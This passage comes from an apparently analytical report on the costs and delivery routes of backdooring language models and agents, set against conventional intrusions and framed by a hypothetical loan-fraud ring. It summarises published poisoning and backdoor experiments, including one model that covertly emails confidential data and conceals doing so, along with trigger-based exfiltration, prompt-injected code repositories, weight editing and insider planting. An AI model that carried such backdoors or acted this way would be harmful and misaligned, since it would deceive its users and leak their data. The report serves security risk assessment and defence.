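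Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, before the altered versions had spread beyond test and frequently updated editions of Linux. The backdoor might have given the attacker access to a large share of the world's Linux servers, but it lasted five weeks and there is no known case of the attacker using it, so it apparently earned nothing. If the work took one engineer two and a half years full-time at $200,000 a year, it cost about $500,000.

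SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for managing company networks. Intruders were inside its systems by September 2019 and practised by inserting harmless code. They then planted a program on the machines that built Orion. When a build started, this program swapped one source file for a doctored version, so developers who checked the stored code saw nothing wrong. From March 2020, customers received the altered updates, which carried SolarWinds' digital signature.

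SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the compromised updates. The White House later counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the intruders went on to exploit, or roughly 0.6% of 18,000. The malware stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then sent the operators the name of the victim's network so they could choose their targets. That solved Herley's problem of finding worthwhile victims, but each chosen network still took skilled manual work. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, estimated that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation. Even if his estimate was ten times too high, few criminal groups could have staffed it.

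The operation ended in December 2020. FireEye, a security company that was among the victims, investigated after its staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. In April 2021 the United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions.

Some attackers will spend years on a hidden change to software that other people install, so the long preparation a neural backdoor needs doesn't rule it out for them. A neural backdoor would also have avoided the delay that led Freund to discover the XZ Utils attack, because a model does the same amount of arithmetic whether or not its weights contain a backdoor. It would have helped the SolarWinds intruders less, because they made their mistake after entering FireEye's network. An attacker who enters a network through a neural backdoor runs the same risk from that point on.

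### Malicious model files and packages

Attackers can get conventional malware to AI developers for much less than either operation cost. The account behind the two trojans in the November 2026 scan of Hugging Face used a method Düzgün calls "plant first and arm later". According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), it uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November and added the templates that launched the trojan on the 26th. The five malicious repositories had been downloaded 2,807 times by the 28th, though one person may account for several downloads.

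Five out of 3.27 million makes the problem look smaller than it is. The malware was in GGUF files, the usual format for running a language model on one's own computer, and only 226,310 repositories had them. That makes the rate about one in 45,000. Other formats have their own cases:

- In March 2026 a file posing as a Qwen2 model gave an outsider control of any machine that loaded it. It was online for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026).
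- In May a copy of an OpenAI release installed an infostealer. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter* (2026) found it among the site's top trending repositories, with over 200,000 downloads in a day, though the number was probably inflated.
- In November an AI agent published the fake Llama model that stole credentials. The program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and leaked the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and investigators saw no sign of a real victim, ThreatRoundup reports.

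Automated scanners give much higher counts. Protect AI, a company that scans Hugging Face's models, has flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models, according to The Next Web (2026). That is over 1% of models, but a flagged issue is not a confirmed attack.

Attackers have also compromised the packages that AI developers install. In December 2022 someone registered the name torchtriton for free on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Test versions of PyTorch, a leading tool for building neural networks, needed a package with the same name from PyTorch's own server, but the installer fetched the one on PyPI instead. That package had over 2,300 downloads, and for five days it copied login keys and other files from developers' machines.

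Two years later, attackers got into the automated release process of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, and shipped versions that mined cryptocurrency. They had code running on machines where people train models, which is the access that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's backdoor needs, and they used it to make a little money. One case doesn't prove much, but mining makes money immediately and doesn't require knowing what the victim's model will do.

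### How AI changes the price

Verizon's data for 2025 fit Sophos' finding that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks. The typical attacker sought AI help with 15 known techniques. When attackers used AI to develop malware, the median result did what 55 known examples already did, and under 2.5% of cases involved rare techniques. Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI for the rise in exploited flaws, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Kutscher likewise does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

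Costs have since changed. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. In Anthropic's tests, about a thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and found dozens of flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let an outsider crash the machine. This figure isn't directly comparable with Crowdfense's prices, because crashing a machine is not the same as breaking into it. Anthropic also had the model write working exploits for two Linux flaws that were already public, for under $2,000 each.

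Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Exploitation may matter more to a fraud ring, because it can use flaws that are already public. The median time to a full fix is 43 days, so there is usually time to exploit one.

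AI also makes obscure software worth attacking. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to find thousands of easy bugs in products with few users, and a lender's home-made upload portal has only one user. They also measured the cost of sorting through stolen data. Searching the Enron emails cost $1.50 with a conventional tool and $60 to $100 with the cheapest language models. The language models found more passwords, which justified the expense if each extra password was worth more than about 40 cents. A single infostealer log sells for at least $5.

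Attackers don't need an account with a leading AI company for this kind of work. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed.

Cheaper intrusion makes a backdoor less attractive, mainly because it lets an attacker try again. If the ring's break-in cost nothing, its expected net value would rise only from $230,000 to $250,000. A second attempt if the first fails, with the same cost, odds and risk, would add $161,000, for a total of $391,000. The backdoor would then have to pay about $4 million to compete, up from $2.74 million. This calculation overstates the value of a second attempt, since a failed first attempt may alert the lender or lead to an arrest.

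Defenders have the same models as attackers, and can use them to find flaws and write fixes first. Ellis argues that AI is shortening the useful life of a flaw for both sides. That would hurt an attacker who has paid $250,000 for a zero-day and hopes to use it for years. But a fix protects the lender only once someone installs it, and according to Verizon's figures, installation is the slow part.

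Patching every software flaw would still leave attackers other ways in. Exploited flaws account for 22% of breaches in finance and insurance. If they account for the same share of the ring's chance of success, and the ring can't switch to another method, patching them all would reduce that chance from 0.3 to about 0.23. The intrusion would still be worth $164,000, against $11,000 for the backdoor. To reduce the intrusion's chance of success to 0.08, where the two are worth the same, the lender would also have to stop most phishing, use of stolen passwords and bribery.

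## What it costs to build a backdoor into a model

The $100,000 the ring spent on its backdoor was also made up, and most of it can't have gone on making the backdoor. Researchers have recently built working backdoors with less than $150 of computing, and some needed only a day or a weekend. That money buys an altered model on the attacker's own disk or a set of poisoned examples, and getting either to a victim costs extra.

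### Training a copy of an open-weight model

Backdooring an open-weight model is easy because an attacker who downloads and fine-tunes it controls every training example. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with between 8 billion and 117 billion weights. The models' task was to fix security flaws, but when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they were also meant to add a line that writes "Hacked" in the system's log. The line is harmless and easy to search for, which makes it a good marker for an experiment.

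Mada trained one adapter for each model, in most cases on 2,500 examples. Of these, 802 were kernel fixes containing the marker. The rest were clean fixes, many to similar code from other projects, so that the model would learn to recognise Linux in particular. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one GPU and cost about $30, or about $150 for all five models if that was the price per model.

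Mada then gave each of the five models 941 test prompts. Every model added the marker in response to all 613 prompts about the kernel and none of the other 328, and still fixed the original flaw every time. Most of the kernel prompts involved files that Mada had kept out of the training data, so the models hadn't just memorised file names, though there were only four such files. The true rate of stray markers could also still be nearly 1%, because 328 prompts are too few to rule that out. At that rate, someone using a popular coding model would probably notice.

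Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity specialist, used far fewer examples. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* that she first taught a model a new coding style, which it kept using even when told to return to the old one. She then used ten examples to make a model write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands. The flaw appeared in answers to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. Larger models were easier to change than small ones. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, which Priyadarshini (2026) also reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

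Antipov doesn't mention a trigger. If there wasn't one, Paxton-Fear's model had less to learn than Mada's, which also had to learn when to misbehave. A model that writes the same flaw for everyone is also much easier to catch. Ten examples are therefore probably too few to create a backdoor that stays hidden.

### A day or a weekend of work

Other demonstrations show more clearly how much labour is involved. For *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) took a few minutes to fine-tune a model with half a billion weights on a desktop computer, using about 200 training examples written by another AI model. In a simulated drug company, the resulting assistant recognised confidential research data, emailed it to an outside address, and then answered the user's question without mentioning the email. Kaplan warns that the model is "deliberately weak" and may not always work.

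In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Chaos Labs tried several approaches within its one-day limit and ended up with a small model that searched for credentials when a user typed "summarize today's meetings". sshh12 (2025), in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, took a weekend to make a model that put backdoors into some of the code it wrote. slabb's blog post *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a larger model, with 7 billion weights, for under $50.

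At $200,000 a year, the salary assumed earlier for the engineer behind the XZ Utils attack, labour costs about $800 a day, or $1,600 for a weekend. Labour therefore costs far more than computing even in these quick jobs, and a price of "$30" omits most of the total. The people who did the work already knew how to fine-tune a model. That skill is now common, but a criminal who buys a stolen password doesn't need it.

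Mada's and Kaplan's employers both sell protection against this kind of attack, so they have a reason to make it look easy. But Kaplan published the code and put the model online for anyone to try, and the costs were broadly similar across the demonstrations.

### Getting examples into someone else's training

When an attacker can only add examples to the victim's training data, the victim pays for the training. But the attacker may get only a few examples in and can't adjust them after seeing the result, so the choice of examples matters a great deal.

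In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) measured how much a backdoor's success depends on which training examples are poisoned. They fine-tuned Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmless requests, to answer with a command that deletes files, or to agree to harmful requests, in each case only when the prompt contained a trigger. For each backdoor, they kept the trigger, the behaviour and the number of poisoned examples the same and changed only which examples they poisoned. The share of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's behaviour ranged from 3% to 80%.

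An attacker can't find the best set of examples by testing them one at a time, because examples affect one another during training. In one test, four well-chosen examples worked 76% of the time, but four copies of the best single example never worked. Trying every combination is also impossible, because there are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine examples from 900. The team instead trained a small language model to predict how well a set would work, used it to screen huge numbers of sets, and did real training runs only for the most promising.

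The search for one backdoor took around 1,500 small training runs of about three minutes each. This added up to 76 hours on one GPU, which Muhamed and colleagues price at roughly $75 to $150. The chosen sets worked 77% of the time on average, compared with 24% for sets picked at random.

That is a bargain for an attacker pursuing a large prize. In the lender example, the probabilities of the other four links in the backdoor's chain multiply to 0.14. Raising the implant link's probability from 0.24 to 0.77 would therefore raise the whole attack's chance of success by about 0.074, which is worth an expected $74,000 when the prize is $1 million.

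But to get this benefit, the ring would have to do a trial run of the lender's training, which requires knowing which model the lender starts from and having similar documents. When the researchers tried their chosen sets on nine other models, the sets beat random ones on six of the nine for two of the backdoors and on only four for the third. A ring that guessed the wrong model might get little for its $150.

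The price is also for a small benchmark, with at most 200 clean examples. A full-size run took 40 minutes, so 1,500 would cost $1,000 to $2,000 at the same hourly rate. The team avoided most of that expense by predicting from the small runs and doing only about ten full-size ones. The chosen sets worked between 58% and 80% of the time. The method also worked on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-weight model, through an online fine-tuning service, where 200 runs were enough to find two poisoned examples that worked 72% of the time.

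### Why the number of documents matters

Before anyone fine-tunes a language model, its developer pre-trains it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by pre-training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

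With 250 poisoned documents the backdoor worked at every model size, but with 100 it didn't work at any. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but they didn't need more poisoned documents. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

An attack that needs a constant number of documents costs far less than one that needs a fixed share of the training text. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest models tested were trained on 260 billion tokens, and the average poisoned document had 1,680, so controlling 0.1% of the text would have taken about 155,000 documents. If each document costs a dollar to write and publish, the attacker would pay $155,000 for that share, but only $250 for the constant 250 documents. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens,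 a 0.1% share would be about six million documents. If the constant number held at that scale, the price would still be $250, and the larger collection of text would give the attacker more places to put the documents.

Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data when they trained a partly finished model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama to comply with harmful requests.

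Muhamed and colleagues found that their chosen examples stopped working completely when they doubled the amount of clean data, which seems to contradict this. But in that test the model learned from all the examples at once in every training step, so the extra clean data directly diluted the poison. When it learned from small batches, as models nearly always do in practice, some runs still reached 71%. This fits a suggestion by Souly and colleagues that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn a backdoor, however many clean ones come in between. An attacker with only a handful of examples still has less margin for error than one with 250 documents.

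The $250 price has two limits. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as backdooring code, according to *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*. The researchers also considered the gibberish backdoor unlikely to pose a significant risk in the most capable models, Fortune (2025) reports. An attacker might use it to disrupt a service, but would make little money from it.

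A cheap attempt to poison pre-training data is also mostly a gamble, because the attacker can't test the backdoor beforehand. Someone fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model can test a backdoor hundreds of times for $150, but almost nobody can afford to pre-train a leading model to see whether 250 poisoned documents would work.

### Editing the weights by hand

Zeng and colleagues edited the weights directly, a method that dates back at least to 2021, when Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin used it on image classifiers. Editing by hand takes a better understanding of the network than fine-tuning does, and fine-tuning is now so cheap that saving on computing is hardly a reason to avoid it. Editing by hand makes more sense for someone who can reach a finished model's file but not its training data.

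### The prices side by side

The money column covers computing only.

| Method | Money | Time | Skill | Behaviour obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters for five coding models (Mada) | About $30 | 14 minutes to a few hours of training per model | One person who can fine-tune models | A harmless line in fixes to Linux kernel code |
| Fine-tuning with ten examples (Paxton-Fear, reported by Antipov) | Under $100 | About an hour | One security specialist | Code that could let an outsider run commands |
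| Adapter for a very small model (Kaplan) | Own desktop computer | Minutes of training | One security researcher | Confidential data sent by email in a simulation |
| Adapter for a very small model (Chaos Labs) | Not stated | One day | A small team | A search for credentials after a set phrase |
| Choosing the best examples to poison (Muhamed and colleagues) | $75–150 | 76 GPU-hours | Machine-learning researchers | Refusals, a destructive command or harmful compliance |
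| Poisoning pre-training (Souly and colleagues) | None, as the victim does the training | Time to write and place 250 documents | Little, if the attacker copies a known method | Gibberish after a trigger |

These prices look similar to those for stolen passwords. But a working password already gets its buyer into the lender's network, while an attacker who has built a backdoor still has to get the compromised model into the lender's systems.

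### From a harmless marker to a useful flaw

Mada's marker was the same line every time, and it was harmless wherever the model put it. An exploitable flaw is much harder to produce. It has to fit the surrounding code, leave the program working, and get past human reviewers and automated checks. It also has to end up in a part of the finished program that the attacker can reach, and the attacker has to find out that it is there.

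Mada says that a realistic version could insert complex flaws that are hard to spot, but the experiment didn't test this. Paxton-Fear's experiment did produce a dangerous kind of flaw, so going from a marker to a real weakness may be easier than Mada's experiment alone would suggest. A careful reviewer might still have caught that flaw.

Subtle flaws also make testing more expensive. A program can search thousands of answers for the word "Hacked" in seconds, but to check for a subtle flaw, someone has to work out whether each piece of code is exploitable and whether it looks innocent. At 15 minutes each, checking the answers to Mada's 613 kernel prompts would take one person 153 hours, or about $15,000 of work at $100 an hour. The attacker would have to repeat much of this work after every failed version.

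AI can do some of this checking for much less, just as it wrote Kaplan's examples. But if an attacker can use a model to find the flaws cheaply, a defender who reviews code with a similar model can find them too. The attacker then needs a flaw that good models miss, and nobody has published an estimate of what that would cost.

Backdoors in agents can be simpler, because the action useful to an attacker may be the same every time, such as sending a document to a fixed address. But Kaplan built both the assistant and the email tool it used. A real company's agent might have different tools, ask for approval before sending anything, or block unfamiliar addresses. An attacker who doesn't know the set-up has to guess it or train the model to handle several set-ups.

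The laboratory prices are therefore most realistic for backdoors that need only one fixed output. The real price could be hundreds of times higher for a backdoor that makes a model write subtly flawed code.

### What the ring would pay

The ring's backdoor is simple, since the classifier only has to label documents with the mark as genuine. The ring still needs realistic pay slips and bank statements as training data, and a mark that a reviewer wouldn't question. It would also have to test the backdoor on a stand-in for the lender's classifier. Two weeks of an engineer's time would cost $8,000, and another $2,000 should cover computing and sample documents.

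If the ring spent only this $10,000, and nothing on delivery, the backdoor's expected net value would rise from $11,000 to $101,000. That is still less than half the intrusion's $230,000. With the other inputs unchanged, the ring would prefer the backdoor only for prizes between about $198,000 and $259,000.

An attacker can already make a backdoor with $30 and an afternoon's work. Yet Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It also notes that there is no reliable way to detect such tampering, so some attacks may have gone unnoticed. If few attackers use backdoors, the reason is more likely to be the difficulty of getting one to a victim or making money from it than the cost of building it.

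## Getting the altered model or data to the target

In the lender example, the ring spent about $10,000 of its $100,000 on building the backdoor, leaving $90,000 for delivery. Delivery usually demands more of an attacker than building the backdoor, but not always more money. Posting text on the web or uploading a model is almost free, but the lender may never use the text or the model. Breaking into the lender's training system or bribing an engineer is much more reliable but also much more expensive.

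In the example, once the backdoor is in the lender's model, the other four links all hold 25.2% of the time, so each percentage point added to the chance of access raises the expected payoff by $2,520. The ring also has to cover the $10,000 cost of building the backdoor and the $15,000 expected loss from getting caught, so it needs about a 10% chance of access to break even, even if delivery is free. If delivery were free and certain, the backdoor would be worth $227,000, slightly less than the intrusion's $230,000.

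The estimates below are for a target like the lender. They are rough, especially the chances that the target will use the altered model or data, because most experiments start with the poison already in place.

| Route | What the attacker must control | Cost of delivery | Chance that a chosen victim uses it | Ability to single out a victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pages and code | Text that a developer may scrape | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | Very low | Only through the trigger |
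| Model hub | An account | Almost nothing to upload, more to attract users | Low | Mostly through the trigger |
| Data supplier | A contract, or many contributor accounts | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | Moderate | Good |
| Training pipeline | Machines or accounts used for training | The price of an intrusion | High after a break-in | Very good |
| Deployed weights | The stored model file | The price of an intrusion | High until the next update | Very good |
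| Person inside the developer | An employee with the right access | Perhaps $1 million | High | Good, through the trigger |

### Public pages and code repositories

The best-known price for poisoning public data comes from image datasets that are lists of web links. The domain names of some linked sites expire after the curator compiles the list, and anyone can then register them and change what later users download. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues recall in *Malice in Agentland* (2025) that Nicholas Carlini and others showed the attack was practical by buying expired domains. In 2022, about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of a dataset with hundreds of millions of images. Curators can prevent this by publishing a hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so that users can reject altered files. The $60 figure is therefore historical and applies to datasets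 without published hashes.

To poison a language model, an attacker can write the poisoned text and post it online. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose, such as a note on a software change, stating that a certain situation called for a command to download and run a script.

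The team tested two kinds of trigger. The first was a file path containing a company's name, which can appear in an employee's own request. With this trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The second was a strange string of characters, which the attacker has to plant in something the agent reads. It worked on only 10.5% of prompts by the same measure. By using a company's name as the trigger, an attacker can choose whose machines set off the backdoor, even without being able to choose who trains on the poisoned data.

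At the 0.1% rate, the poison came to 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. At a dollar per document, these would cost $60,000. The attack still had some success at 0.0005%, or about 300 documents.

Hu and colleagues assume that the poisoned text gets into the training data, but a real attacker can't count on that. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this kind of poisoning "spray and pray", because the attacker doesn't control whether the text survives the developer's filters, gets selected for training or has the intended effect. Even a large campaign isn't guaranteed to work. Russia's Pravda network has published millions of articles on about 150 websites, and Banerjee found no good evidence that they had got into training data and changed how models behave. Chatbots do sometimes cite the articles, but they find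 them through web search.

There is better evidence that public text can create a backdoor. Banerjee reports that typing "!Pliny" removed the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4. The model's training data included many X posts about jailbreaks by a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who apparently hadn't meant to cause this. Banerjee and Aarne also say that Pliny backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, by placing text in public code repositories. If this was deliberate, it is an exception to Semgrep's finding that nobody was publicly known to have poisoned a widely used open model on purpose. These two cases don't show how often such attempts succeed, because failed attempts rarely become public.

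This route passes the access test, because posting text requires no break-in. It is still a poor choice for the fraud ring, which would have to wait for a developer to train a new model and for the lender to adopt it.

An attacker who can put text in front of an agent has a faster option than poisoning its training data. *Trojan Horse* (2026) describes a system that automatically poisons code repositories so that coding agents working in them misbehave, without any change to the agents' training. It got agents to insert backdoors into software more than 90% of the time in every setting, after an average of about five trials per repository. A training-data backdoor triggered by a strange string also requires the attacker to get text to the agent. Poisoning the training data makes more sense when the trigger is a file path that the victim supplies.

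### Uploads to a model hub

Anyone can open an account on a hub and publish an altered model or adapter, but getting people to use it is difficult. An unknown upload on Hugging Face competes with more than three million other public models. Apart from the copied OpenAI release that reached the trending list, the malicious uploads described earlier had few downloads. The five repositories in the November 2026 scan had 2,807 downloads in total.

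Downloads also overstate adoption, because people try models and discard them, and automated systems fetch copies. If one download in 100 led to a working deployment, the five repositories would have reached about 28 deployments, none of them chosen by the attacker. For the ring, a 1% chance that this lender adopts its model would add only $2,520 to the expected payoff, about a quarter of what the backdoor cost to build.

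An attacker can attract more users with a model that performs well, but poisoning can reduce performance. *Kerkoporta* (2026) found that fine-tuning a coding agent on poisoned examples could not produce a reliable backdoor without damaging ordinary performance. It also cites a finding that fine-tuning small coding models, even on clean data, lowered their scores on agent tasks by about five points. Its attack therefore adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, to recover the lost performance. With that extra stage, producing a model people want to use costs more than the $30 demonstrations suggest.

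Boisvert and colleagues, at the software company ServiceNow and several universities, found that poisoned models scored better than the originals. One model completed 39% of a set of customer-service tasks after poisoned fine-tuning, up from 23% before any fine-tuning. But someone choosing from a model hub would compare it with other fine-tuned models, so this result doesn't show that users would choose it.

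The same study tested what happens after a developer adopts a backdoored model. The researchers took models fine-tuned on data that was half poisoned, then fine-tuned them again on thousands of clean examples. The backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time on the customer-service tasks and nearly always on web-browsing tasks. An attacker who publishes a model can poison that much of the training data because nobody else sees it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft also warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both let an attacker run code on a victim's machine.

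An altered model can also spread beyond its first users. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites work showing that backdoored adapters spread when people merge them with other models and upload the result. This increases the number of deployments but gives the attacker even less control over who uses the model. A trigger based on a company's name or one of its systems can limit the attack to chosen victims, as long as they use the model.

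An attacker can upload an altered model without breaking in, so the main alternative to a backdoor is still ordinary malware in the same file, which is simpler and more useful against careless victims. A backdoor can reach even victims who scan their downloads well, because scanners and safer file formats don't check how a model behaves once it has loaded, as *Model-as-a-Trojan* points out.

### Data and labelling suppliers

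A supplier knows who its customers are and often what they want to train, so an attacker can single out a victim much more easily through a supplier than through the open web. The attacker could set up as a supplier, bribe someone who labels data, or join a project that accepts public contributions.

Boisvert and colleagues tested two ways of poisoning the records that developers use to fine-tune agents. Each record shows what an agent saw and did during a task. In the first, the attacker supplies some of the records. Poisoning 2% of them was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. The customer-service dataset had about 4,000 clean records, so 2% is about 80 records. Two commercial-style safety filters were no more likely to flag poisoned records than clean ones.

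In the second, the attacker never handles the dataset but controls a website or tool that the developer's model uses. The developer has a strong model perform tasks and records what it does. Hidden instructions in the website or tool make the model do something harmful, and a smaller model trained on these records learns to do the same. The backdoor worked 92% of the time when 2.3% of the web-browsing records were poisoned, and every time when 5% of the customer-service records were.

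These success rates are high for so little data, but the developer had to have bought the poisoned records or visited the poisoned site first. The second attack also required the strong model to obey the hidden instructions. If the finished agent would obey them too, the attacker can skip the training and use prompt injection on it directly.

A supplier may also be able to sell data that appears to do no harm. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach models to consult an outside service that the attacker controls. Right after fine-tuning, the models consulted it at most 0.2% of the time, so a customer's test would probably find nothing. Clean reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on tasks like those in training, because the service gave correct answers and models that used it earned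 higher rewards. The rate was only 13% to 30% on separate test tasks, and the attack works only if the model can contact the service during training.

When the public contributes training data, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, assume that the resources an attacker needs are roughly proportional to the amount of data compromised. The attacker has to create and maintain accounts and get past moderators, and developers can limit how much each person contributes. They also searched for training settings that make a model harder to poison, and the best ones increased the share of poisoned data needed by three to five times, with little loss of accuracy.

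Suppose a developer collects 10,000 documents from the public and accepts at most 20 from each person. An attacker who needs to supply 2% of them must submit 200 documents through ten accounts. If training settings made the model four times as resistant, the attacker would need 800 documents and 40 accounts. Both are possible, but 40 accounts that all submit documents with the same odd mark are much more likely to attract attention than ten.

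If the lender trains its classifier on past applications, the ring could submit forgeries that carry the mark, but the lender would have to label them "genuine". A ring that can get 200 forgeries past the existing checks has little need for a backdoor. The ring could instead submit real pay slips that carry the mark, but the classifier could recognize those as genuine from other features, so it might learn little about the mark.

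Data suppliers usually pass the access test, because selling training examples doesn't give them access to the buyer's computers. Contributors who can also alter the model's input in use have an alternative to a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a backdoor is pointless if its trigger takes up 5% to 10% of the input, because an adversarial example of that size can fool an unmodified model. An attacker who breaks into a real supplier could instead steal and sell the pay slips and medical records it holds.

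### The target's training pipeline

An intruder who controls the machines or accounts used for training can change the data, the code or the finished weights. Unless someone notices, the victim will almost certainly use the altered model. The intruder can also learn what the data filters catch. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet data for later stages of training less strictly than the public text used for pre-training, because developers expect attacks from outside.

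If the ring breaks into the lender only to plant a backdoor, it spends at least as much as on a conventional intrusion and gives up most of the value. Suppose it has the same 0.3 chance of getting in and the same $50,000 expected loss from getting caught, and spends $20,000 on the break-in and $10,000 on the backdoor. The remaining steps reduce the overall chance of success to 7.6%, and the attack loses $4,400 on average. If the training machines were twice as easy to reach as the money, the attack would be worth $71,200, still less than a third of the conventional intrusion's $230,000.

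Attackers who gain access to trusted code have used that access to steal. In June 2026 a worm called Miasma spread through dozens of Microsoft's code repositories and stole credentials from AI coding tools, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*. Stolen credentials, like the cryptocurrency mined in the Ultralytics case, already have buyers, whereas a backdoor may take months to earn the attacker any money.

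This route therefore often fails the access test, with two main exceptions. The first is when the training machines are separate from the systems that hold the money, so an intruder can alter the classifier but can't change a loan record. The second is when the intruder has broken into a model's developer to reach its customers. Stealing from the developer wouldn't reach them, so the backdoor should be compared with putting malicious code in the developer's other software.

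### Replacing weights in deployment

An attacker who can write to the place where a deployed model is stored can replace it with an altered copy. This avoids the training process and any checks on the data, and it lets the attacker choose exactly which organisation gets the backdoor. The effort is again mostly in the intrusion, because Zeng and colleagues needed only 23 example sessions to work out the edits to seven neurons in an agent with 8 billion weights. The altered model ran the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of tests that included the trigger.

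Banerjee considers most direct changes to weights fairly easy to detect, because adding random noise or setting weights to zero leaves obvious traces or makes the model worse. This reasoning applies better to sabotage than to a careful edit of seven neurons. A more dependable check is to record the approved file's hash and regularly compare it with the hash of the file in use. This reveals any change to the weights, unless the intruder can also change the recorded hash.

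An edited model is harder to detect without a trusted copy to compare it with. The automated checks that Zeng and colleagues tested flagged 91.4% of edited models but also 9.7% of clean ones.

Replacing the classifier's weights makes sense for the ring only if the model file is less well protected than everything else. Some companies keep models in separate online storage, and a stolen key might open only that storage. Even then, the lender's next model update would remove the backdoor, so the ring can't count on using it for long.

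### A person inside the developer

An employee who helps train the model can plant a backdoor without breaking in, and knows which tests the altered model has to pass. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior managers can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly with the data and weights, and their actions may attract less notice.

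A bribe has to make up for the risk of prosecution and the loss of a career. Five years' pay for an engineer earning $200,000 a year would be $1 million, the same as the bribe for a programmer in Buldas and colleagues' example. A bribe that size would equal the ring's entire prize. An attacker could pay less by recruiting someone with another reason to help, or by getting an accomplice hired, but either takes time and may fail.

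Whether an insider has a reason to use a backdoor depends on the employer. A loan reviewer at the lender doesn't need one, because the reviewer can approve the ring's applications directly. An engineer at the company that made the lender's base model has no access to loans, so a backdoor may be the engineer's only way to affect them. If all customers receive the same weights, the engineer can't send the backdoor to the lender alone, but a trigger tied to the lender's name or documents would keep it inactive elsewhere.

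If the developer also ships software and the engineer can change its code, the engineer could instead send malware to the same customers, much as the SolarWinds intruders did. A neural backdoor is the better choice if the developer reviews its code more strictly than its training data. That may be common if Banerjee and Aarne are right about how lightly developers vet the data used in later training.

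## The chance that a backdoor works, lasts and goes unnoticed

A backdoor in the lender's classifier has to keep working until the ring uses it. In the example, the chance of this was 70%. Recent experiments suggest that this is far too high for an ordinary backdoor but about right for the best ones that researchers have built to withstand later training.

### Filtering and later training

Developers can remove some poisoned data before training starts. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) had a language model rate how worrying the conversations looked in samples of 100 from the training data. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.1%, one of three was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But Hu and colleagues' pre-training attack poisoned at most 0.1% of the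 data, and at that rate nine out of ten such samples would contain no poison.

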